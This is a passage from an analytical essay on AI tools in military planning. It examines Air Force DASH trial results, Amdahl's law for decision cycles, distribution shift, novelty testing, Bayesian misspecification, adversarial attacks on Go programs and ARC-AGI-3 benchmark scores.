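The most quoted result comes from DASH 3, in September 2025, for which six companies and one Air Force team built tools to generate complete courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute that accounted for risk, fuel, time, aircraft mix and routes. With the best tool, 97 per cent of the plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

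The comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for the people overall. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans scored, so 97 per cent could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 97 out of 100. The company behind the best tool had also standardised every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a real crisis, someone would have to do that work again whenever new information arrived in an unfamiliar format.

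The Air Force had deliberately made conditions hard for the people in the trial. They had an hour for problems that ranged across air, space, sea and the electromagnetic spectrum, though most had trained for air operations. One had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of them. Their normal systems hold classified data on real weapons, but the trial used unclassified approximations so that the companies could take part. A crew doing a familiar task on familiar systems would probably have scored above 48 per cent, but nobody tested how far above.

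The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. This is a notable gap, given the infrared weapon in DASH 2. Ohlund's team watched for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce, and saw none, though the developers had designed against them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the plans about 80 per cent solutions and a good starting point. That need not contradict the 97 per cent figure, since an officer may want to improve a plan that could already work.

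Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. So DASH 3 is good evidence that software can write workable drafts much faster than people who are new to the problem. It is weaker evidence about experienced staffs, and it did not time the other 12 steps.

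### What the trials of 2026 added

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in an experiment called MASH, the multi-decision version of DASH. In each simulation, three tools from different developers ran in sequence, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Airmen worked with members of the Space Force, and four allied countries observed. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

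The only figure from MASH comes from one participant. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. A tasking therefore took about ten minutes with the software, compared with 8 seconds in DASH 2, because it included the work that people still did around the tools. The crew also had a week's practice while the developers improved the software, so the tools alone may not account for the whole gain.

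The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* reports that another DASH followed in July. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the operation. Henley says in the article that the researchers' data supported the operators' favourable view, but the article gives no speed or quality figures. Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer.

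Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part of the series, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that teams of people and machines will outperform either working alone. Assisted crews in the trials were faster than unaided ones, which offers some support for the claim that teams outperform people alone. The published results do not compare assisted crews with the software alone.

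### Slower searches and earlier steps

Army planners in small units have hours to work with, rather than the minutes battle managers get, but they have less help. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype for leaders of companies and smaller units. The prototype takes the planned route and expected enemy positions from the map software that soldiers already carry and recreates them in a simulator. In one mode, the leader watches a simulation of the plan. In the other, software agents use reinforcement learning, trying many ways of doing the mission and learning from the score each attempt earns.

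Corbett requires an answer in less than six hours on a computer costing about $5,000. That limit is demanding because learning of this kind can take days or weeks and has to start again for each new mission. DASH 3's tools could finish in under a minute because the developers had done the preparation beforehand. The Army prototype has so far covered one squad of about ten soldiers against another in a mock village, without vehicles, artillery, aircraft or scouts. A study of how much time the prototype saves leaders is still to come.

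The scoring shows how much a machine's "best" plan depends on the people who set the points. Destroying the enemy squad adds 5 points and losing one's own subtracts 5. Each enemy death adds 0.45 and each friendly death subtracts 0.5. Leaving aside the tiny rewards for movement, an attack that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of the ten attackers scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5. Running out of time without a fight scores zero. A victory with fewer losses would score higher, but near-total loss would still rank above waiting, which few commanders would accept. Corbett's team can change the point values, but someone must first notice that they are wrong.

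In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) avoided the long training by giving a language model excerpts from military doctrine and asking it to draft plans. They tested the drafts in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, against an expert human and reinforcement-learning programs. Plans are easy to compare in a game because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, which a headquarters does not have.

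Before any of these tools can draft a plan, somebody has to decide what the problem is. American joint doctrine calls this step mission analysis. The staff works out its tasks, the limits on what it may do, the facts it can rely on, the assumptions it must make and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty language models on this step. Experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents, and wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good briefing. Another language model graded the briefings. In an earlier check, it had agreed with a panel of four planners at least as well as they agreed with each other.

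The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. On average, the models met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement that no document contained. Six in ten failures were omissions, which a commander reading a fluent brief will find hard to spot. The models scored only 31 per cent on identifying what the commander needed to find out before deciding. The benchmark has no briefs written by people, so it does not show that officers would do better. The four planners agreed with each other only moderately. Software may write the plans that follow a briefing in under a minute, but those plans will probably also lack whatever the briefing left out.

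### Where the minutes go

DASH 3 timed only one step of the cycle, and speeding up one step shortens the whole cycle by a much smaller proportion. The 360-minute cycle that illustrated Brehmer's model showed the same effect. Suppose a headquarters needs 60 minutes for one cycle. Its officers spend 19 minutes writing three plans, the human time in DASH 3, and 6 minutes checking them, at 2 minutes each. They spend the other 35 minutes reading reports, discussing them, obtaining approval and sending orders. Software then cuts the writing to one minute.

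| Minutes spent on | Other work | Writing plans | Checking plans | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write 3 plans | 35 | 19 | 6 | 60 |
| Software writes 3 plans | 35 | 1 | 6 | 42 |
| Software writes 10 plans | 35 | 1 | 20 | 56 |

Writing becomes 19 times faster, but the cycle with three plans becomes only 1.43 times faster. The general formula, which engineers know as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is

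speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the improved step used to take, and s is how many times faster that step has become. In the example, p is 19/60, or about 0.32, and s is 19, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.683 + 0.017) = 1.43. Even if the software wrote plans instantly, the cycle would still take 41 minutes. To get below that, the headquarters has to shorten another part of the cycle, such as the wait for approval.

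The formula assumes that the other steps stay the same. In the third row of the table they don't: ten plans take 20 minutes to check, and the saving falls from 18 minutes to 4. With twelve plans the saving disappears. At this rate, the 300 options for each problem in DASH 2 would take ten hours to check, so a crew will look only at the few that the software ranks highest.

Better plans could also shorten the checking. If each human plan has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, and the chances are independent, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of three is viable (1 − 0.52³). A single plan from the best DASH 3 tool would have a 97 per cent chance, so a staff that trusted the figure could check one plan instead of three and finish in 38 minutes. This is the best case for such software, because the staff gains both speed and quality, but it depends on the 97 per cent holding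 outside the trial. The commander would also have only one plan to consider, and even if viable, it might not fit the commander's priorities.

A headquarters could also divide the checking among several officers, or have another program do part of it. Fuel and distance are easy to check automatically. But a checking program that used the same data as the first would also have approved the infrared weapon, because that data didn't include the cloud. An officer could find out about the cloud by looking out of the window or telephoning the weather section.

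The trials roughly follow the pattern the formula predicts. In DASH 2, the software alone was about 120 times faster than people. For people working with the software, the gain was sevenfold in DASH 1 and, by one captain's account, five- or sixfold in MASH. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a fivefold gain is still large for a crew with more targets than it can handle. In MASH, it meant completing more taskings in the hour, which helps when the problems are many and similar.

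A headquarters facing one difficult decision could instead let the software write three plans in one minute, check them in six, and spend the remaining 18 minutes looking for evidence that one of its assumptions is false. The cycle would still take 60 minutes, so a trial that measured only speed would record no gain.

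## Why a new situation can defeat a fast system

Those 18 minutes are most useful when the situation is unlike any that the software's developers anticipated. A situation is novel if it differs from what a person has trained for, or from what designers built a system to handle, in a way that matters to the decision. A launcher in an unusual shade of green is not novel if the analyst and the detection software both still recognise it.

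*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes how US Navy researchers are fitting the kinds of novelty that armed forces may meet into a general classification. The work is part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and aims to measure whether software can detect that something is new, work out what it is and adjust to it. The difficulty depends on where the novelty lies, which may be in the officer's experience, the data, the categories the software uses, or an enemy's deliberate effort to look unlike the data.

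### Four kinds of novelty

Sometimes a situation is new only to the person. An officer who has spent her career in the desert might take over supply planning for an Arctic exercise, with software that holds decades of records on what cold does to batteries, fuel and engines. The battle managers in DASH 2 who rarely worked with satellites or destroyers were in a similar position. Software can help a great deal because many past cases resemble the present one, even though the officer hasn't seen them.

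In other cases the software has learned the right type of object but was trained on few or no examples of it in its present form. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson's account of a test that Military Times dates to 2021. An experimental program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, by the general's rough estimate, but rated its confidence at 90 per cent.

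A system can also meet something for which it has no category. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles because its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds, and its design did not allow for a reflection that looked like a launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, and later explained that he did not expect a nuclear war to begin with only five missiles. Similarly, a planning tool that tracked only the state of the runways would have had no category for Spain's refusal to allow the use of its bases in 2026.

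An enemy can also create a new situation on purpose. In autumn 2023 observers first saw Russia covering the wings of its Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers with tyres, according to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top. In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russian trucks in occupied Ukraine had appeared with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

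These experts explain why the paint should work, but nobody has published figures on how many trucks it has saved. Humphreys adds that a person can easily see through the disguise, but an operator who checks only flagged objects may not look at a painted truck. Developers could make the software more tolerant of odd patterns, but the Belgian specialist Geert De Cubber warned against too much tolerance, because a detector for military buses could then mistake school buses for them.

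### Distribution shift

The Air Force test and the striped trucks are both examples of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A distribution describes how common each kind of case is. Suppose a detector identifies 95 per cent of objects correctly in oblique images but only 25 per cent in images from directly overhead, and 95 per cent of its test images are oblique. It will score 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.25, or 91.5 per cent. In a campaign where 80 per cent of the images come from overhead, the same detector will score 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 39 per cent. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without a description of the cases it was measured on, which is one reason for caution about the 97 per cent in DASH 3.

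The same image can come to mean something different. If civilian drivers in occupied territory began to use surplus green army trucks, the pictures would look exactly like those in the training set, but the right answer would have changed.

A program's stated confidence may stay high while its accuracy falls. In one common design, a classifier with three categories, say launcher, fuel truck and bus, scores how well the image fits each one. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 give the launcher e⁴ / (e⁴ + e + e), or 91 per cent. Scores of −2, −5 and −5 mean that the image fits nothing well, yet they also give the launcher 91 per cent, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. General Simpson did not explain how the Air Force program calculated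 its confidence, so this is only a possible reason for its 90 per cent.

The usual remedy is more varied data. Makers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle and in all weathers, but nobody can do that with Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers fill the gap with artificial images generated from the real ones they have. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus (2023)* states that AI needs many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. The drone war over Ukraine is a partial exception, since it yields new images every day and both sides keep adapting to them. Developers would have no such chance in a first strike or the opening week of a war.

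### Ten nights of movement

More observation usually makes a headquarters less likely to be wrong, but it can have the opposite effect when the true explanation is not among those being considered.

Suppose an enemy division sits across a river, and a program assigns probabilities to two plans the division might be following. Under plan A, the division will attack, and the probability of columns of vehicles being on the roads on any night is 0.6. Under plan B, it will hold its position, and the probability is 0.3. The program starts by giving each plan 50 per cent. The division is actually following plan C, which is to withdraw. Under plan C the probability of vehicles on the roads is 0.9, but the program doesn't include this plan.

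The program updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on each explanation by the probability that it gave to what then happened. Each night with movement multiplies the odds on A against B by 0.6/0.3, so they double. After n such nights in a row the program's probability for A is

P(A) = 0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ)

| Nights of movement in a row | Program's probability for A | Chance of this run if A is true | If B is true | If C is true |
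|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | 7.8% | 0.24% | 59% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.0006% | 35% |

After ten nights the program gives plan A, an attack, a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the commander may move reserves to the river to meet it. Yet ten such nights in a row had only a 0.6 per cent chance under A. The program's arithmetic is correct, and it shows only that A fits better than B. The 99.9 per cent assumes that one of the two plans is true, but on a commander's screen it will look like the probability of an attack.

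Faster observation makes this worse. If drones watched ten roads, and the sightings were independent with the same probabilities on each road, ten sightings would raise the program's estimate to 99.9 per cent in a single night.

This problem is familiar in statistics. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that comparing the probabilities of candidate models cannot reveal what is wrong with all of them. They compare the scientist to a principal whose agent is a program that treats it as certain that one of its models is the complete truth, while the scientist knows that none of them is. In their own work, they had modelled American voting on the assumption that income affects votes equally in every state. When they graphed survey answers beside the model's predictions, they saw that the gap between rich and poor voters is much wider in poor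 states such as Mississippi, and they then built a better model.

The headquarters needs the same kind of check, a test of absolute fit, to show whether the evidence is plausible under the favoured explanation instead of whether it is more plausible than under the rival. Under Plan A, movement should occur on about six nights in ten. The chance of movement on six nights in a row is therefore 4.7 per cent, just below the 5 per cent that statisticians often use as an alarm level. By the sixth night the program gives A a probability of more than 98 per cent, so the commander would receive the alarm and the near-certain estimate on the same night.

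Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, show mathematically how a program could raise such an alarm itself, by allowing for the possibility that the observations rule out every hypothesis on its list. Their proofs extend to processes with some randomness, but only if the statistics of those processes stay the same over time, and an enemy can change plans. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) examines a different remedy, in which a program updates its beliefs more conservatively than Bayes' rule requires. Its predictions become accurate if the truth is a blend of the models it holds. A blend of A and B could match a true rate of 45 per cent, which lies between 30 and 60, but not one of 90 per cent.

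Testing for absolute fit also has drawbacks. A headquarters that tracked 200 unrelated indicators, all behaving as expected, would still get about one alarm at the 0.6 per cent level, and staff who have chased several false alarms may stop looking. An alarm shows that A fits badly but doesn't identify withdrawal as the explanation. An enemy who guessed what the headquarters expected could also avoid an alarm by moving on only six nights in ten while withdrawing. The Hoover Institution (2026), reviewing past surprises, calls misleading others about one's intentions the easiest way to achieve surprise.

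### Johnson on automating the loop

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, draws on Boyd's account of orientation to argue that armed forces are automating the loop for the wrong reason. They want to complete it faster, but Johnson argues that observations mean little without the context that orientation supplies. Machine learning applies patterns from past data to the present, but war produces situations with few precedents, and for a nuclear crisis developers would have to rely on simulated ones. The system's goals and predictions then drift away from events. Speed makes the drift harder to correct because each step sets off the next with little slack, a condition the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling. MASH's chained tools would be a mild example of tight coupling.

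In Johnson's account, people reason differently. They use abduction, or inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, and they can think about their own thinking. At the river, abduction would mean asking why vehicles were on the road almost every night and inferring a withdrawal.

Johnson explains well why a program limited to A and B would fail, but he gives less reason to think that an officer would succeed. His two historical examples had opposite outcomes. Petrov judged the warning correctly (Johnson writes that Petrov overrode a launch directive, but the system had only issued a warning). In 2003, however, the automated system of an American Patriot battery mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the operators failed to correct it, and an American F-18 pilot died. Two cases cannot establish how often people correct a mistaken system, and Johnson presents his article as theory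 to guide later empirical work.

His strongest claim, that AI cannot reliably complement commanders in understanding the strategic environment, also goes further than the rest of his article supports. He accepts that software can highlight unexpected patterns in intelligence feeds, which contributes to understanding. And he considers only narrow AI, meaning programs for a single task. That covers the Air Force's target recogniser but not the general-purpose language models the Pentagon has since bought.

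Johnson's claim about what armed forces reward is better supported. The published results of the 2025 trials do not show whether crews understood the scenario better with the software than without it.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) draws on economics to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Good data and clear judgment should become more valuable as prediction becomes easier, just as people want more butter when bread becomes cheaper.

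Better prediction can create a hard decision where there was none before. Suppose that a staff leaves a convoy alone because it cannot tell whether the convoy carries ammunition or refugees. Nobody has to work out what destroying the ammunition would be worth. If software then puts the probability of ammunition at 95 per cent, somebody must decide whether a one-in-twenty chance of killing refugees is acceptable.

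Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics and administration. They expect people to do better where data are sparse and goals are in dispute, as in strategy. They think people and machines should work together where data are plentiful but judgments are difficult, as is typical of intelligence and planning. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with sparse data, as in their example of targeting, because the system has a precise instruction but a poor basis for carrying it out.

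A new situation can move a task from one of these groups to another without warning. Choosing a base for tanker aircraft was ordinary logistics, with good data and an agreed goal, until Spain refused. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that people are needed to recognise when and why the available data are no longer relevant.

They also predict that an enemy facing software that solves a problem well will change the problem, or "go beyond the training set". The tyres and the stripes support this prediction. They expect adversaries to attack judgment as well as data, by spreading disinformation and presenting targets that are morally difficult to strike. They therefore conclude that wars with AI may be longer and less decisive than most forecasts assume. This is plausible, but the length and decisiveness of a war depend on much besides software, and camouflage on trucks is weak evidence for the conclusion.

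*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), an earlier paper co-written by a proponent of the economic argument, qualifies that argument. It found that prediction and judgment complement each other only while judgment is not too difficult. In complex settings, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether the prediction allows the decision to be automated. For example, an air-defence commander who sets firing rules in advance exercises judgment once, and the system then applies it to every missile. Better prediction will therefore make judgment more important in some tasks but not in others. Lindsay, in an article from Georgia Tech, leaves open whether some parts of judgment could also be automated.

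The four-part scheme also has a gap. Goldfarb and Lindsay match prediction to the "orient" step of Boyd's loop. But the program at the river predicted competently from the hypotheses it had, and better judgment about how damaging an attack would be would not have added the withdrawal to them. Boyd would treat adding it as part of orientation. In the economists' scheme, it could belong to the human work of deciding which predictions to make, although it seems too important to leave implicit. Even if judgment does become more valuable, a headquarters won't automatically have more of it. *Prediction and Judgment (2021)*, the later journal version of their argument, warns that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war.

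### Brenner on strategic surprise

A strategic surprise is a major move by another state, such as an invasion, that a government fails to expect in time. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not end such surprises. His first reason, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025), is that the necessary data are often missing. Some targets, such as North Korea, are hard to spy on. Laws and secrecy rules keep other data apart, and adversaries plant false information. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he adds that artificial training data don't solve this problem, because they imitate the past.

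Brenner's best example is Cuba in 1962. The United States flew no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything of the kind. Brenner thinks that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. This seems right, because although a model can give an unprecedented act a small probability, it has to base that probability on something other than a count of past cases.

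Brenner's second reason is that the future depends on choices that people have not yet made. Governments respond to each other's preparations, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. He also cites a paradox named after Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise. The riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and the less risky it becomes. The air-base trap works the same way, because a staff is unlikely to suspect a plan that seems too elaborate. A program could learn to allow for the paradox, but the enemy could then allow for that.

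His conclusion is modest and easy to accept, and these arguments support it. Few people claim that software will abolish surprise, and scholars called it inevitable long before machine learning. The Forge, an Australian military education site, lists Handel, Richard Betts and James Wirtz among those who regard it as inherent in international politics. Commanders would rather know whether software will make surprises rarer or shorter. Brenner does expect AI to improve short-term political forecasts and defensive planning, and he values warnings that come hours or days earlier. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and Cuba shows why. The analysts were wrong in September, but a U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, early enough for President Kennedy to respond with a blockade instead of an invasion.

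### People also cling to the wrong picture

Brenner's own historical examples are the best evidence for the other side. In 1973 Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. People made both mistakes without being misled by a machine. Brenner says that AI cannot open a closed mind, and he may be right, but people's closed-mindedness is not a reason to leave the work to them.

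*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think (2025)* reports surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who gave over 63,000 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. When they put the chance at 90 per cent, the statements were true 58 per cent of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and 96 per cent of participants would have done better if they had made every estimate less certain.

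The 58 per cent resembles the Air Force program's 25 per cent at the same stated confidence, but the comparison is loose. The officials were answering quick survey questions, many of them on matters of fact, and would have put more effort into a real decision. The article also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. Time and professional habits may therefore matter as much as being human. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. Such training teaches people to say 70 per cent instead of 90, but it doesn't give them an explanation they have overlooked. The article's advice that analysts should always consider several hypotheses would help with that.

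General-purpose language models might help here too. Developers train them on a wide range of text, including military history, so a staff could ask one why else an enemy division might be on the roads for ten nights running. Its suggestion can be useful even if nobody thinks it likely at first. Suppose the model suggests a withdrawal, and the sceptical staff gives that 1 per cent and splits the other 99 equally between A and B. Applying Bayes' rule to the same ten nights then raises the probability of a withdrawal to 54 per cent and lowers that of an attack to 46.

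For the calculation to work, somebody must make a specific estimate of how often a withdrawing division would move at night. A hypothesis such as "the enemy is up to something" fits any evidence and so predicts nothing. An enemy can also put the same question to a similar model and choose a plan that isn't in the answer. There is still little direct evidence on whether the suggestions are good. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI, lists states' ability to understand and adapt to their surroundings among the things that AI may either enhance or threaten, but this is based on interviews with security leaders, not on tests. The language models in MA-Bench did poorly at a closely related skill, identifying what a commander still needed to find out.

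The commander at the river needed to know which way the loaded trucks were driving, because they head towards the river before an attack and away from it in a withdrawal. A drone could show this, while an eleventh night's count of vehicles would add little.

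## How machines have done on tests of new situations

The program at the river could not have reached the right answer, because nobody had put a withdrawal on its list. Researchers can test whether a better program would at least detect that something was missing. They let it adapt to one situation, change something without signaling the change, and record what it does next.

### Changing the world without warning

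DARPA built a research programme on this method, and the Navy's work on kinds of novelty belongs to it. The programme's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as a situation that breaks an assumption, stated or unstated, about the actors in a domain, their surroundings or how they interact. The agency objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. It therefore had some teams write novelty generators, which alter a game or simulation in ways that are hard to predict, while others wrote agents, programs that choose actions and had to cope with the changes. A government team checked the results. DARPA's examples included a chess game whose objective changes and a poker game in which sevens become wild.

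DARPA asked for separate scores for detecting a change and responding to it, because an agent can do either without the other. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes the scores for a program that plays Monopoly, in which evaluators might change the rents or rearrange the properties. Detection accuracy was the share of trials in which the program reported the change without raising a false alarm before it. Recovery was the program's win rate after the change divided by a baseline program's win rate before it. If the baseline won 60 per cent of its games and the program won 45 per cent after the change, recovery would be 0.75.

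The condition about false alarms is strict. If a program wrongly reports a change in 2 per cent of normal games, and each trial opens with 30 normal games, its chance of avoiding a false alarm in them is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. Even if it never missed a real change, it could not score much above 55. Without the condition, however, a program that reported a change in every game would get a perfect score.

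*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles scored in the same way, also counts how many new tasks an agent attempts before it reports the novelty. The best possible score is 1. In a headquarters, each task after the first would be another decision based on a mistaken understanding of the situation.

Chadwick and colleagues applied the method to a simulated air attack, in which an AI agent flies a fighter against an ammunition store defended by two missile launchers. The missiles have always had the same range, but then the range increases. The agent flies into the extended range and loses the aircraft. It does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are also shot down. The researchers offer this as an illustration and give no figures on how often it happened.

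They also list changes at eight levels, from single objects to the rules and goals of everyone involved. A launcher might turn out to be a decoy, a damaged sensor might report false data, or the launchers might stop guarding the store and hunt the fighter. Changes at higher levels aren't necessarily harder to detect.

The scoring gives the agent 1 for destroying the store in time without losses, 0.5 for turning back unharmed, and 0 for losing an aircraft or running out of time. An agent that maximises its average score will therefore press on whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Few commanders would risk a crewed aircraft at those odds. Scoring a failure at −4 instead of 0 would raise the break-even point to 90 per cent, since 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. A successful mission also counts as proof that the agent understood the change, although an aircraft might survive because its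 route happened to stay out of range.

DARPA planned for SAIL-ON to run for 42 months from October 2019 and end with a demonstration on a military problem. In early 2023, Chadwick and colleagues were still testing with a few fixed missile ranges and designing a richer scenario. Related work continued, and *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) attempted to measure how complex different domains are. However, no scores from the military scenario seem to be public, so SAIL-ON is more useful as a method than as evidence about military systems.

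### An opponent who plays strangely

Even in the board game Go, where the rules never change, an opponent can play in ways that are new to a program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any human. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

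Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. Some of the same researchers later tried more thorough fixes, including repeated rounds of this training and a different network design. Some of the fixes stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still win.

KataGo's ordinary results did not reveal the problem. Similarly, a trial that averages a planning tool's performance over typical scenarios won't show how it does against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses. The researchers could practise against KataGo as much as they liked, whereas an enemy would not normally have a copy of a headquarters' software. But the attack also worked on other Go programs, so practising on a similar commercial product might be enough.

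### Puzzle games without instructions

General-purpose language models learn from a much wider range of material than a Go program does, so they might cope better with something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, tests this with a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, with no explanation of what they do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution, over several levels that build on each other. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games.

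Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two solved in full. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some ordinary people solved each game, although many people failed at some games.

A model's score on each level is the number of actions a typical successful person takes divided by the number the model takes, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores (1/2)², or 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, so the easy first level of a five-level game carries one fifteenth of the marks. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent according to the paper's April revision. A model could earn about that score by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games and completing nothing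 else.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In the standard version, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself between moves. A second version, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets long. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to none.

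Comparisons between models are misleading when they mix the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the same two features also helped Sol. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

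The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing companies' models, while the 99.9 per cent score is closer to what a customer could get from Astra. The adapter differs from the kind of help the foundation had warned about at launch. Researchers at Duke University had used a few public games to build a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The adapter contains general memory features, and its result covers a whole set of games that the foundation keeps private. An armed force that buys a model should still test it in the software its officers will use, since a change in memory alone raised the score by 37 points here.

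Some of the models' original difficulty may have come from reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the private games in March, cleared every level in all five. The copies were not exact, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But the result suggests that a near-zero score in March did not always mean a model could not work out new rules.

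The newest scores are higher. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter. The winner of the foundation's annual competition reached 72.56 per cent with open-source software that runs offline. The competition uses a different set of private games, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Offline software particularly interests armed forces because they keep their most sensitive networks off the internet.

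### How far the puzzles resemble war

In one respect, Astra came closer to Boyd's idea of orientation than anything in the Air Force trials. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote compact notes on the objects in a game, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. In a separate setup where it could write and run code, it modeled a maze with moving patrols and wrote a tool to check the model's predictions against what happened, a check that the program at the river did not have.

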